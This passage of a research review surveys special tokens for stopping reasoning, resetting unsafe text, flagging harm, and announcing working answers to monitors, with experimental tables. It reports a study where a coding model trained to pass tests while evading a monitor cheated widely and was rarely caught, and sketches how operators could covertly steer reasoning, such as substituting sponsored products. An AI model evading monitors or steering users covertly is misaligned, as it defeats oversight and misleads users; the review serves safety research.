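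Settle also uses a stricter label, which counts an answer as settled only if every later answer, including the last, agrees with it. In one trace, a model working out an angle in a pie chart reached the right answer, 107°, after 1,235 tokens, but later changed it to 106° and then back. A rule that stops at the first matching answer would have stopped at 1,235 tokens, whereas Settle counts the answer as settled only from 1,573 tokens onward.

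For each of up to 40 points in a trace, let y be 1 if the answer has settled and 0 if not, and let p be the probability of the end-of-thinking token. Training minimises

−[ w · y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

summed over these points, plus a penalty for changing the model's predictions anywhere else. With w = 0.10, training gives a settled point only a tenth of the weight of an unsettled one, so stopping too early is the more expensive mistake. If 90% of the points in a group that the model can't tell apart are settled, the best value of p is

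0.1 · 0.9 / (0.1 · 0.9 + 0.1) ≈ 0.47

The token's probability is therefore deliberately lower than the probability that the answer has settled. The model still stops fairly soon, because it can also stop at each later point. With p at 0.47, it has a 72% chance of stopping within two points.

The labels are made without an answer key, so a model that settles on a wrong answer also learns to stop there. This saves tokens that wouldn't have corrected the answer, but the stop token is no evidence that the answer is right. Basing the labels on the correct answers would have changed only 689 of 40,000. But the researchers had chosen 50 training problems of intermediate difficulty, and the difference could be larger on problems that the model usually gets wrong.

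Brown and colleagues compared Settle with other methods on MATH-500, using Qwen3-4B. Here an unfinished response counts as wrong:

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.9% | 4,829 |
| Settle, w = 0.10 | 94.4% | 2,904 |
| Settle, w = 0.25 | 93.6% | 2,355 |
| Imitating traces cut at the first settled answer | 87.5% | 2,345 |
| The same, with a penalty for changing the model | 93.0% | 3,884 |
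| Imitating the shortest correct solutions | 94.1% | 4,493 |
| Separate controller, model frozen | 90.5% | 4,038 |
| Halt Vector | 93.8% | 4,165 |
| DEER, 100-trial setting | 94.8% | 3,153 |
| DEER, tuned for shorter outputs | 94.0% | 2,795 |

The most informative comparison is with imitation of the cut traces, which used the same traces and labels. Settle was 6.2 points more accurate at almost the same length. Imitation teaches the model both where to stop and the words leading up to that point, while Settle trains only the decision to stop and uses a penalty to keep the model's other predictions from changing. Without the penalty, the model repeated the end-of-thinking token or gave no final answer, and its accuracy fell to 0.03%.

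DEER came closest. It pauses during reasoning to generate trial answers and stops when the model is confident enough in one. Its most accurate setting beat Settle by 0.4 points but used 9% more tokens, so the choice between them depends on the price of those tokens. DEER was also much slower, taking 521 seconds on 100 problems in batches of 32, compared with 302 for Settle and 324 for the original model. Settle reduced tokens far more than it reduced time on this test, but with one problem at a time it cut the median wait from 13.3 seconds to 7.7.

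Settle's small gain in accuracy over the original model comes from finishing within the length limit. When the software forced an answer from unfinished responses, the original model scored 95.2% and Settle 94.7%, a difference within the margin of error.

On other tests, Settle always saved tokens but did not always preserve accuracy:

| Test, with forced answers | Original model | Settle | Tokens saved |
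|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.1% | 94.5% | 43% |
| OlympiadBench | 66.6% | 70.4% | 36% |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 55.6% | 55.9% | 13% |
| AMC 2023 | 93.4% | 90.8% | 36% |
| Minerva | 48.2% | 44.5% | 49% |

The biggest saving came with the biggest loss, which suggests that the model was stopping too soon on Minerva.

Settle also provides a rare test of whether the end-of-thinking token's probability, measured at points in recorded traces, predicts that the current answer is right and will stay right. Before training, the AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance. After training with w = 0.10, it was 0.83. Some of this could reflect length, since answers late in a trace are more likely to have settled, but among points at exactly the same length the AUROC was still 0.81. Among answers that were already right and at the same length, it was 0.70, so the trained probability helps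 predict which right answers will last, though it would often be wrong about a particular one.

It is hard to say whether a dedicated token would have done better. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, Settle reduced the average length from 5,112 tokens to 3,135, while ESTAR reduced it from 3,962 to 635, and each lost 0.2 points of accuracy. But the two studies used different settings, and ESTAR had trained on the MATH-500 problems. Software can also veto a stop without a new token, because budget forcing already does this with the existing one.

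### Ending a search

A model that is guessing one of the facts shouldn't end a search just because it is sure of its answer. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) proposes stopping when the retrieved text supports every fact that the question requires. A separate verifier, a fine-tuned three-billion-parameter model, decides when the software should end the search. Roh and Han did not change the search agent or train a stop token.

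HALT starts with a list of expected claims. For the question about Utzon, one claim would be about his date of birth and another about the opening of the Opera House. After each round of searching, the verifier compares the new sentences with every claim and labels each pair as a match, a partial match or no match. The software keeps the best label so far for each claim and stops once every claim has a match.

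Where the claims come from makes a large difference. Gold claims come from the benchmark's own notes on which facts answer the question, so they are available only in experiments. Generated claims come from a model that has seen nothing but the question. Roh and Han tested both with a three-billion-parameter agent that had up to eight rounds, and that used all of them on 78 to 88% of questions:

| Test | Accuracy, full search | Accuracy, gold claims | Rounds saved, gold claims | Rounds saved, generated claims |
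|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 18.4% | 19.9% | 37% | 17% |
| HotpotQA | 30.6% | 29.7% | 45% | 18% |
| MuSiQue | 8.3% | 8.6% | 20% | 2% |

With generated claims, HALT kept less than half of the savings on the first two tests and almost none on MuSiQue. In a timed run on 100 HotpotQA questions, the average time per question fell from 47 seconds to 31 with gold claims and 41 with generated ones. HALT reduced time and searches but increased the total number of tokens, because the verifier has to read so much text.

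Roh and Han tested whether HALT could have lowered accuracy by as much as two percentage points. With generated claims, they could rule out a loss that large on all three benchmarks. With gold claims, they could rule it out on two but not on HotpotQA, where the loss could plausibly have been as high as 2.6 points. Two points is a generous margin for an agent this weak, since on MuSiQue it would be about a quarter of the agent's right answers.

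A larger agent, with seven billion parameters, nearly always stopped by itself, so HALT with gold claims saved only 6 to 9% of its rounds. But on 51 to 79% of questions, it stopped before the verifier had matched every claim. Roh and Han made the agent continue on those questions until all the claims matched or it ran out of rounds. Accuracy over all questions rose by 8.2 points on HotpotQA, 2.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 4.3 on MuSiQue with gold claims, and by 7.1, 2.8 and 3.6 with generated claims.

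Generated claims were therefore nearly as good as gold ones for detecting that a search had ended too soon, but much worse for deciding when one could end early. This is probably because a badly worded claim may never match anything, so the search continues unnecessarily. That cancels the benefit when the aim is to search less, but only adds some extra searching when the aim is to avoid stopping too soon.

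More searching explained part of the gain, but not all of it. On the HotpotQA questions where the agent had stopped too soon, accuracy rose from 16.2% to 32.3% when it continued until the claims matched, compared with 31.1% when it always used all eight rounds.

The verifier makes mistakes, though. When Roh and Han replaced a question's claims with those of a different question, HALT should almost never have stopped. On 2WikiMultihopQA it stopped on 3% of questions, down from 59%, but on HotpotQA it still stopped on 20%, down from 68%.

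All these tests used a small pool of passages that contained the necessary facts. When the agent had to search the whole of Wikipedia for HotpotQA questions, HALT found every gold claim supported on only 6.4% of them and saved 4% of the rounds. The agent was right on 39% of the questions where HALT found full support, compared with 11% overall. In that setting, the verifier's decision is more useful for judging which answers to trust than for deciding when to stop.

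### Discarding a whole response

Two other methods let a model remove text it has already written, which none of the methods above can do. In *SequenceMatch*, Cundy and Ermon (2023) trained a model to use a backspace token that removes the token before it. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained a model to use a reset token that discards everything it has written so far.

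If a model begins to comply with a dangerous request, it can emit the reset token and write a new response. The abandoned text remains in the model's context while it writes the replacement, so the model can take account of what went wrong. Once the response is complete, the software deletes the token and all the text before it. The software has to hold back the first version until then, or the user could read it before it is deleted.

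The training data paired safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt. For supervised fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues used a safety classifier to find an opening of the unsafe response that was already harmful. The model learned to follow that opening with the reset token and the safe response. They left the unsafe opening out of the loss so that the model wouldn't learn to write it.

The researchers then trained the model with direct preference optimization. After an unsafe opening, the preferred continuation was a reset and a safe response, and the rejected one was the rest of the unsafe response. To discourage needless resets, they also trained the model to prefer an ordinary safe response over one that started safely, reset and then became unsafe.

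They compared models trained with and without the reset token on the same data, using 1,033 prompts that invite unsafe responses. They measured usefulness with MT-Bench, which scores answers to general questions from 1 to 10:

| Model and training | Unsafe, no reset token | Unsafe, reset token | MT-Bench, no reset token | MT-Bench, reset token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning only | 10.6% | 9.0% | 5.05 | 4.88 |
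| Gemma-2-2B, both stages | 10.8% | 6.1% | 5.20 | 4.96 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning only | 5.3% | 4.8% | 6.67 | 6.82 |
| Llama-3-8B, both stages | 5.2% | 1.5% | 6.68 | 7.12 |

After both stages, the reset token reduced unsafe responses by 44% in Gemma and 71% in Llama. The abstract says Llama became four times as safe, based on an initial unsafe response rate of 6.1%. The results table lists that rate as 5.2%, which would make Llama about three and a half times as safe. Usefulness rose slightly in Llama and fell slightly in Gemma.

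These results came from choosing the most likely token at each step. Random sampling raised the ordinary Llama model's rate of unsafe responses to 14.4%, compared with 2.8% for the model with the reset token. Taking the safer of two responses from the ordinary model was still less safe than taking one response from the model with resets.

The same classifier, Llama Guard 2, filtered the training data, chose the reset points and graded the final responses, which weakens the evaluation. If the classifier misses some kind of harmful text, the model may never learn to reset after producing it, and the test won't detect the failure.

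Fine-tuning alone taught the models how to use the reset token, but they hardly ever emitted it. On the safety prompts, Llama reset in 0.2% of responses after fine-tuning and 49.9% after preference training. The second figure is far higher than the rate at which the ordinary model produced unsafe text, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some resets followed harmless openings. In one published example, a user asks for a manifesto in favour of violence, and the model writes only the harmless word "Sure," before it resets. The reset there seems to indicate that the request is dangerous, or that the model was about to comply, rather than that the text so far is unsafe.

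Outside the safety tests, the models almost never reset. On the safety prompts, users had to wait about a second longer for the first words they could keep, and the system produced usable text about 12% more slowly. Lowering the reset token's logit by 5 removed most of this slowdown with little effect on safety, while lowering it by 20 doubled the share of unsafe responses.

### Replacing only a passage

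Discarding a whole long answer is wasteful when only one sentence is a problem. In *BSAFE* (2025), Sel, Li and colleagues trained models to retract only the offending passage. The model emits a backtrack token, copies the passage to identify exactly which text to remove, emits a replace token and writes a new version. It can then continue the answer. Each safety policy can also have its own backtrack token, so an operator could make the model stricter about one kind of content without changing how it handles other kinds.

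Gemma 2 27B wrote the training examples, which were answers that turned harmful partway through, and supplied a correction for each harmful passage. Some of the faults were minor. For example, in an answer about what makes a good leader, it corrected "He is smart and confident" to "They are smart and confident".

Usefulness hardly changed on two maths tests:

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH before | MATH after |
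|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.4% | 66.6% | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1% | 63.4% | 49.8% | 49.3% |

Maths solutions rarely contain anything offensive, so these tests would not reveal whether a model deletes acceptable passages from a history essay or medical advice. The safety tests have a similar gap. In the main comparison, Sel and colleagues placed harmful text in the model's response and checked whether the model recovered. The share of harmful outcomes fell from more than half to less than a tenth. This is good evidence that the models could abandon text they hadn't written, but it doesn't show how often they would retract text they had written themselves.

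Retraction may also work less well for other kinds of error. Zhang and colleagues point out that unsafe text is often easy to recognise once it is written, while an invented fact or a mistake in reasoning can be much harder to spot. An assistant that has written the wrong age for Utzon has to notice the error before a reset token can help.

### Marking harmful text without removing it

In *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Detection with Special Red Flag Tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained models to emit a red flag token when the text was harmful or about to become so, while changing the rest of the output as little as possible. They report that this largely preserved the models' usefulness. The token separates detection from correction, because the model doesn't have to refuse or write a better version. Software decides whether to hide the response, stop it or send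 it to a person.

A red flag token has to be accurate to be useful, but its mistakes do less harm than those of a reset token. If the model flags a harmless paragraph, a reviewer can read it and let it through. After a mistaken reset, the user gets a different response and may never learn that the first one was fine. Red flags also make it easier for an operator to measure how often a model starts to write something harmful, because the flagged text can stay in the log with its mark. Software that handles resets has to save the discarded text separately.

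## Announcing a working answer so that a monitor can step in

A long reasoning trace may contain nothing for a red flag token to mark until the last line, where the model settles on a dangerous action. To step in before then, a monitor (a program or second model that reads the output and can intervene) would have to infer the action from pages of unfinished reasoning. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (May 2026), Cui and colleagues trained models to announce what they are about to do.

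Their models emit an "answer" cue whenever their working answer changes, a "continue" cue before reasoning further and a "stop" cue when they commit to an answer. The researchers tested two model families on competition maths (AIME 2025), the cooking text game Cookingworld, and Hazardworld, in which an agent collects objects on a grid while obeying a rule about dangerous squares.

### Cutting traces to find the working answer

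Suppose a problem asks how many numbers from 1 to 30 are divisible by 4 or 6. A model counts seven multiples of 4, then five multiples of 6, and adds them to get 12. It then notices that it has counted 12 and 24 twice, corrects the total to 10 and checks it. If the researchers cut this trace after each of the five steps and make the model answer, they might get 7, 12, 12, 10 and 10. They would then embed only new answers, placing 7 after the first step, 12 after the second and 10 after the fourth. A "continue" cue follows 7 and 12, and a "stop" cue marks the point where the model commits to 10.

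Each forced answer takes only a few tokens, so the labels take little compute to produce compared with the traces. But the method suits answers that are a number or a short phrase. If the model were writing a report, each embedded draft could be longer than the reasoning around it. Cui and colleagues suggest that a model could keep such drafts in a separate document.

A forced answer may also fail to reflect what the model has worked out. *VERS* (2026) let a model reason until four consecutive forced answers agreed, then compared several ways of continuing from the same text. Returning the agreed answer scored 13.7 percentage points lower than letting the model reason to the end, while closing the reasoning and letting the model write out its answer scored 3.9 points lower. The method of getting the answer therefore made a difference of almost ten points, and a model that learned an "answer"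 cue from forced answers would learn the worse method.

The cue also doesn't show how likely the model is to keep its answer. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) measures this by cutting the reasoning off at every tenth of its length, sampling 16 continuations from each cut and counting how many end in the original solution. Depending on the model and the setting, the median share first reached 90% after 40 to 80% of the reasoning. Before that point, a model might announce an answer that would often change if the model were rerun from the same place.

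### Why prompting and reinforcement learning failed

Prompting and reinforcement learning didn't produce the cues because the models stuck to any answer already in their reasoning. A model's second answer was almost always the same as its first, so reinforcement learning had hardly any successful revisions to reward.

Cui and colleagues later tested the fixation separately. They took 100 traces from a model trained on the cues, cut each one at the second "answer" cue, and gave the text to a model without that training. The text included the first answer and all the reasoning that had led the trained model to change it. The model without cue training still repeated the first answer 73% of the time.

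The figure is striking, but Cui and colleagues describe no matching run with the first answer removed. Without one, it's hard to tell how often the untrained model copied the embedded answer and how often it reached the same answer from the reasoning. It may also have treated the unfamiliar cue as a template to fill in again.

Other researchers have found that first answers tend to persist even when nobody embeds them. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), a model answered questions directly and then again with full reasoning, which often led to the same wrong answer. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that a wrong first step usually leads to a wrong final answer, including in Qwen3-8B, one of the models that Cui and colleagues trained. Difficulty explains part of this, since a model that gets a hard question wrong at first will often get it wrong at the end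 too.

Supervised fine-tuning did work, but only for part of the training. Early on, the models performed worse than before training and still got the format wrong. Later they used the cues properly and performed at least as well as before training. With still more training they kept the format but got worse at the tasks. Cui and colleagues suspect that fixation caused the early problems and that the later decline came from the known harm of training a model on its own output. Anyone repeating the work would need a separate set of problems for choosing when to stop training, because choosing by the test score would make the result look better than it is.

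Cui and colleagues had a second reason to avoid reinforcement learning. It would have required rewarding the model for what it writes in its reasoning, and a model trained this way can learn to hide misbehaviour rather than give it up. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, produced an example by rewarding a coding model for passing visible tests while evading a monitor. That model cheated in 86.3% of its solutions, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. Cui and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning only on a monitor.

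### Task scores and forced cues

On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 69.2% after training on the cues. That is a gain of about two problems out of 30, which can happen by chance even in an average over three runs. On Hazardworld, Qwen3-8B succeeded 46% of the time both with and without cues. Cui and colleagues state in their abstract that the cues do not reduce performance, but in their conclusion they make the safer claim that performance matched or improved in "nearly all" combinations of model and task. The scores are good evidence that the cues did no great harm, but only weakly support the idea that they made the models better at maths.

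To intervene, a monitor needs the model to obey cues that the model didn't choose. In the forcing test on AIME, the models always obeyed "stop" but obeyed "continue" in only 31 to 34% of cases. Cui and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models reliably follow both. In an appendix, they more carefully call the cues strong learned tendencies whose influence varies between tasks.

The difference between the two cues isn't surprising. When a model is about to stop, its reasoning usually reads like a finished argument, and a single token inserted to make it think again has to outweigh all of that text. A forced "stop" only makes the model answer earlier than it otherwise would. A monitor can therefore cut reasoning short but can't count on making the model reconsider.

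Inserting an end-of-thinking token does not always stop a model from reasoning. In *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) inserted the ordinary token into four models at points chosen by two early-exit methods. Sometimes the model kept reasoning in what should have been its answer, then emitted a second end-of-thinking token and answered properly. Averaged over five tests, this happened in 34% of responses from QwQ-32B with one method and 23% with the other, but in only 1 to 3% from Qwen3-14B. In a closer study of one model on MATH-500, it never happened after the model had ended its reasoning by itself.

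In a 14-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, the median overrun with one of the methods was 4,674 tokens, followed by a 463-token answer. A test that checked only whether the reasoning section had closed would count this as stopping on cue. The low rate for Qwen3-14B makes it plausible that the smaller related model did stop, but a monitor's designer should measure the length of everything that follows the cue.

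Some of this unwanted reasoning also helped the model answer correctly. Koh and colleagues increased the 14-billion-parameter model's attention to the inserted token, which ended most of the overruns. But accuracy on the 99 MATH-500 responses that had overrun fell from 91.9% to 79.8%.

### A monitor that saves tokens

The efficiency monitor is a weaker model that doesn't reason before it decides. At each "answer" cue it reads the trace so far and chooses whether the main model should continue or stop. Cui and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with these rewards:

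| Where the trace would end | What the monitor does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Stops when the working answer matches the final one | +1, and up to 0.2 more for stopping early |
| Right answer | Tries to continue past the end | −1 |
| Wrong answer | Stops at any point | +1, and up to 0.2 more for stopping early |

They added a small reward for continuing, because early in training the monitor tended to collapse into giving the same decision every time.

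The last row of the table covers dead ends, where the model would reason at length and still fail. Stopping there saves tokens but doesn't correct the answer. The researchers used this row only for maths. In Cookingworld, a bad move may not have a visible effect until many turns later, so they couldn't label a single turn's reasoning as a dead end.

The monitor pruned up to 50% of the wasted tokens, meaning those a perfect monitor could have saved. If a 10,000-token trace reaches its final answer after 6,000 tokens, a perfect monitor saves 4,000 and one at 50% saves 2,000, or a fifth of the trace.

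When the monitor could read the full reasoning on AIME, it learned to follow the argument and stop just before the model would have stopped, which shortened successful traces but did little about dead ends. Cui and colleagues then removed the reasoning and left only the sequence of working answers and the number of lines between them. In the example above, the monitor's input would be 7, then 12 one step later, then 10 two steps after that. Surprisingly, removing the reasoning made the monitor better at cutting dead ends, because it had to learn which patterns of changing answers tend to end badly. These patterns come from one kind of problem, so a monitor trained on AIME might misjudge a model that has good reason to change its answer on other kinds.

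Cues also gave the monitor better moments to decide. When the researchers ran it after every reasoning step, training soon broke down, and in Cookingworld the monitor that watched plain reasoning never earned any reward. They trained each monitor only once, though, so the collapse could partly be due to chance. The shaded bands in their plots reflect smoothing rather than differences between runs.

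An answer that has stopped changing can also change again if the model keeps reasoning. In the *VERS* experiment, closing the reasoning once the answer had settled lowered the score by 7.1 points on questions where the settled answer was wrong, because the model lost the chance to correct it.

Other systems intervene without training the main model to emit a signal. *MetaCtrl* (2026) has a separate controller read the latest step of a frozen model's reasoning and pick one of four commands, including "continue" and "stop". *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) tests rules for stopping an unmodified model early and returning the answer it gives when probed, while limiting the risk of losing a correct answer. The best rule saved 19.6% of all tokens on GSM8K and 24.9% on MATH-500. A model fine-tuned to reason less saved much more on both. These figures cannot be compared directly with the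 50% for cues, which has a different denominator. A fair comparison would run all the methods on the same traces.

### A monitor that blocks unsafe actions

In Hazardworld, the agent collects a ball, a box and a key while seeing only the squares near it. It must also follow a rule, such as entering lava no more than three times or avoiding grass after picking up the ball. The researchers placed the objects and hazards so that the rule would matter on the way to each object. An agent that breaks the rule too often fails.

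Cui and colleagues first trained a language model as a monitor, to classify stretches of reasoning as leading to a safe or an unsafe action. After ten million tokens of training, its F1 score was 60% on reasoning with cues and 48% on plain reasoning. The cues seem to help, but the monitor had already scored 58% with cues before training, and during training its score rose from 12% to 60% and then fell to 33%. The researchers judged neither version reliable enough to deploy.

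They then replaced the language model with a rule-based filter built from the outcomes of actions in the training games. The filter had an F1 score of 99.54%. As the agent reasons, the software saves each safe action that appears after an "answer" cue. If the agent ends on an unsafe action, the software substitutes the last safe one, or does nothing if there isn't one.

| Set-up | Success | Average reward | Average reward, with zero for breaking the rule too often |
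|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 4.86 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-8B with cues | 46% | 4.64 | 2.45 |
| Qwen3-8B with cues and filter | 96% | 3.99 | 3.99 |

Across 30 test scenarios, each run once, the number of successes rose from roughly 14 to 29. The cues alone changed nothing, so the improvement came from adding the filter and the substitution together. The table doesn't include the plain model with the same filter, so it is unclear how much the cues contributed to the 50-percentage-point gain.

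Several versions of that missing row would be easy to build. The software could skip a turn whenever the plain model chose an unsafe action, or prompt the model to try again. It could also interrupt the plain model's reasoning at each step and prompt it for an answer, as Cui and colleagues did to make their training data. That labelling method comes very close to pulling safe candidates out of the middle of ordinary reasoning, which they write isn't possible. The cues produce the candidates with less computation, which could matter a great deal in a system that has to act quickly.

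The best evidence for the cues is that a safe action had been announced earlier in more than 80% of the traces that ended in an unsafe one. But under the game's default settings, the agent must avoid only about 21% of the squares inside the grid, so a random move would often be safe too. A comparison with random safe moves would show whether the saved candidates were any better at getting the agent to the key. The filter's substitutions lowered the average reward by 14%. Some of them presumably brought back a move that the model had rejected for a good reason.

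A filter this accurate also does the hardest part of monitoring, which is separating safe actions from unsafe ones. In a small game, software can learn from outcomes which moves break a rule. An agent that edits a company's code or sends its email has no such filter, and a monitor with an F1 score of 60% would often keep the wrong candidate. The experiment shows that announced answers are useful to an overseer who can already tell which actions are safe.

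### Training the reasoning instead of adding cues

Two later papers describe attempts to make ordinary reasoning easier to monitor without cues. They are alternatives to the work of Cui and colleagues, not replications of it.

Anwar and colleagues reward a trace for making the model's output more predictable. For each prompt, they sample several traces and their outputs, then compare each output's probability after its own trace with its average probability across all the traces. The reward is the natural log of the ratio of these probabilities, divided by the output's length. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the log is ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.1. Training doesn't involve a monitor, so the model gets no feedback on how to evade one. The researchers also penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, to discourage it from inventing a private code.

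In the coding model that had learned to evade its monitor, this cut cheating from 86.3% to 26.6% of solutions and raised the monitor's detection rate from 1.4% to 37.4%, with false alarms on 3.9% of the solutions without cheating. In another experiment, monitors read part of a model's reasoning and predicted whether its response would be unsafe, a task similar to the one the language-model monitor failed at in Hazardworld. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe cases) rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. The reasoning sometimes grew longer, roughly doubling on a test of ethical judgments, which works against the token savings that cues are meant to bring.

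In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe how something added to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, had influenced them. They tried training the model to imitate a guided copy of itself, reinforcement learning, and a mixture in which the copy gives feedback on the model's own attempts. All three methods generally helped monitors.

They also show that a monitor's success rate can mislead. Suppose a model gives the suggested answer 80% of the time with the suggestion and 40% without it. At least half of the suggested answers it gives with the suggestion are then due to the suggestion. If the monitor detects the influence in 60% of all these answers, its detection rate among those the suggestion caused could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, depending on which ones it caught. In one test, a score using the optimistic bound rose by 12.45 points after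 training, while the score using the pessimistic bound fell by 6.22.

### Hidden steering

Whoever runs a model can insert the cues as well as read them. Most people use a model through a website or another company's software, which may hide the reasoning. Cui and colleagues warn that a platform or intermediary could use the cues to steer the model without the user's knowledge or consent.

The forcing results suggest how providers could misuse these tokens. A provider short of computing power could insert "stop" early in every trace, and customers would notice only slightly worse answers. A provider could also copy the Hazardworld set-up with a different filter. If a shopping assistant's reasoning moved from a sponsored product to a cheaper one, the software could save the sponsored product when the "answer" cue marked it, then substitute it for the cheaper one at the end. The recommendation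 would not look tampered with, because the model had considered that product.

Cui and colleagues call for clear disclosure when an operator controls reasoning this way, and for careful validation and adversarial testing. Disclosure would be easier to check if the software logged the source of each cue, because an inserted "stop" is otherwise identical to one the model generated.

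## Whether a token reports what happens inside the model

Even if a log shows that a model generated a token itself, the token may not reflect anything that happened inside the model. A model could learn to write "verified" after sentences that merely look like the ones people verify. Getting from "the model emitted this token" to "the model was in this state" takes four premises, and each needs its own test:

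| Premise | What it claims | A test that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model emits the token whenever the same situation comes up | Run the same prompt many times, and reword it |
| Accuracy | The token matches the fact it names | Compare it with an answer key, a tool record or another independent measure |
| Dependence | The token changes with the state it names, not merely with surface features of the text | Change the state and keep the text, or change the text and keep the state |
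| Robustness | All this still holds on new tasks, and when a different token would please the user | Try unfamiliar material, then a user who wants a particular answer |

Most of the experiments described so far measured accuracy, and a few measured robustness. Dependence is harder to test because a researcher needs a way to measure or change the state. If the state is inside the network, the researcher has to work with activations, also called hidden states, which are the vectors that each layer computes for each token.

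### A token that follows dates

Suppose an assistant writes short histories of companies, and a "verified" token after a sentence should mean that the assistant looked that sentence up. Half of the sentences in its training data contain a date. The assistant had looked up 90% of the sentences with dates and 10% of the others. As a shortcut, the model learns to emit the token after every sentence with a date and after no others.

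This token does well on the obvious tests. It gives a sentence the same mark on every run, and it marks 90% of sentences in new company histories correctly. Its AUROC on those histories is 0.90, well above what ReVISE's tokens reached.

Even if a user begs the assistant to mark everything as verified, the token appears in the same places, because its placement depends only on the dates. So a token can be unaffected by what the user wants and still not accurately report what happens inside the model.

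Splitting the sentences by whether they contain a date reveals the shortcut. Within each group, the model does the same thing for every sentence, so the AUROC is 0.5. Editing the transcript also reveals it. The token stays if a researcher deletes the lookup but keeps "The first shop opened in 1932", and disappears if the researcher keeps the lookup but changes the sentence to "The first shop opened during the Depression". On recipes, which rarely contain dates, the model would mark almost nothing, however much it had looked up.

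The easiest test is to predict the token with a program that only searches for dates. This program uses no information about the model, yet it predicts the token perfectly. A full copy of the model could also predict every token, because everything a model computes comes from its input. But when a much simpler rule does just as well, the token may not be reporting what happens inside the model.

Examining the model's activations wouldn't necessarily show whether the token reports an internal check. The activations would contain information about whether a sentence has a date, so a researcher could use them to predict the token very accurately and wrongly conclude that it reports such a check.

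A similar problem has turned up in research. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences about everyday behaviour into two groups according to a model's activations, then showed the model some examples and had it sort new sentences. Its success seemed to show that it had access to its own activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) repeated the experiment with simple classifiers that received only the vectors for the input words, before any layer had processed them. These classifiers matched or beat the model when the groups were based on the main directions in which the activations varied. When the groups were based on a direction unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than always guessing the larger group.

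### Predicting its own behaviour

Another way to test dependence is to look for privileged access, meaning knowledge a model has of itself that another model lacks even when given the same text and training data. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour. For example, a model might continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo". In a separate session, the researchers showed it the same list and asked what the second letter of its answer would be. The model had to give the correct prediction, "o", without writing out any reasoning.

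After training each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, they trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They then tested both on kinds of prompt that neither had seen in this training:

| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

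Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so the result can't come from one of them being more capable. A lack of data doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

Binder and colleagues also changed a model's state and checked whether its reports changed to match. They trained GPT-4o on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training also changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts, but it included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own answers matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

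This is good evidence of dependence, but the models' predictions were wrong about half the time. On longer outputs, the models did no better than a simple guess at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or even the length of their response. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by internally working out the start of its answer, which would explain why it fails on long ones. If so, a token about the next few words is more likely to reflect real self-knowledge than a token about the next thousand.

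The advantage also disappeared when the models predicted whether a hint or a user's doubt would sway Llama's answer, a question that matters for oversight. Llama was 74.5% accurate about itself, and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate about Llama. The training also didn't consistently improve the models on tests of self-knowledge that were less similar to the training task.

Later results conflict. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to judge claims about their own and each other's behaviour, and each judged claims about the other as well as the other did. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's own explanations help to predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models do, even stronger ones. This was also true of Gemma 3, which writes no separate reasoning trace that could give it an advantage. Capability may explain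 part of the conflict, since GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in the 2024 experiments. The tasks also differ a lot.

The evidence of privileged access is weaker for a token that marks an answer as right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were right. The judge's strength mattered more than whether it had written the answer.

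*Masked by Consensus* (2026) points out that agreement between models makes any self-knowledge harder to detect. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 90 of 100 questions. The second model's results are enough to predict the first model's on those 90, so only the other ten can reveal whether the first model knows something extra. The paper compared how well classifiers predicted a model's correctness when trained on its own activations and when trained on another model's. When a model's own activations gave an advantage, they were also better for predicting other models' correctness, which suggests that they represented the questions better in general.

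An operator can act on an accurate correctness token even if another model could have produced it. But in that case, the token's accuracy is no evidence that it reports what happens inside the model.

### Reading correctness from hidden states

A token can only report information that the model's activations contain. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for information about whether the answers that six open models reach partway through their reasoning are correct. They split each reasoning trace at words such as "wait" and used another model to extract and grade the answer in each piece. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the hidden state at the end of each piece whether its answer is right.

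These are the AUROCs for one of the smaller models, a version of Llama 8B trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The last column is a test of logical reasoning, and the others are maths:

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
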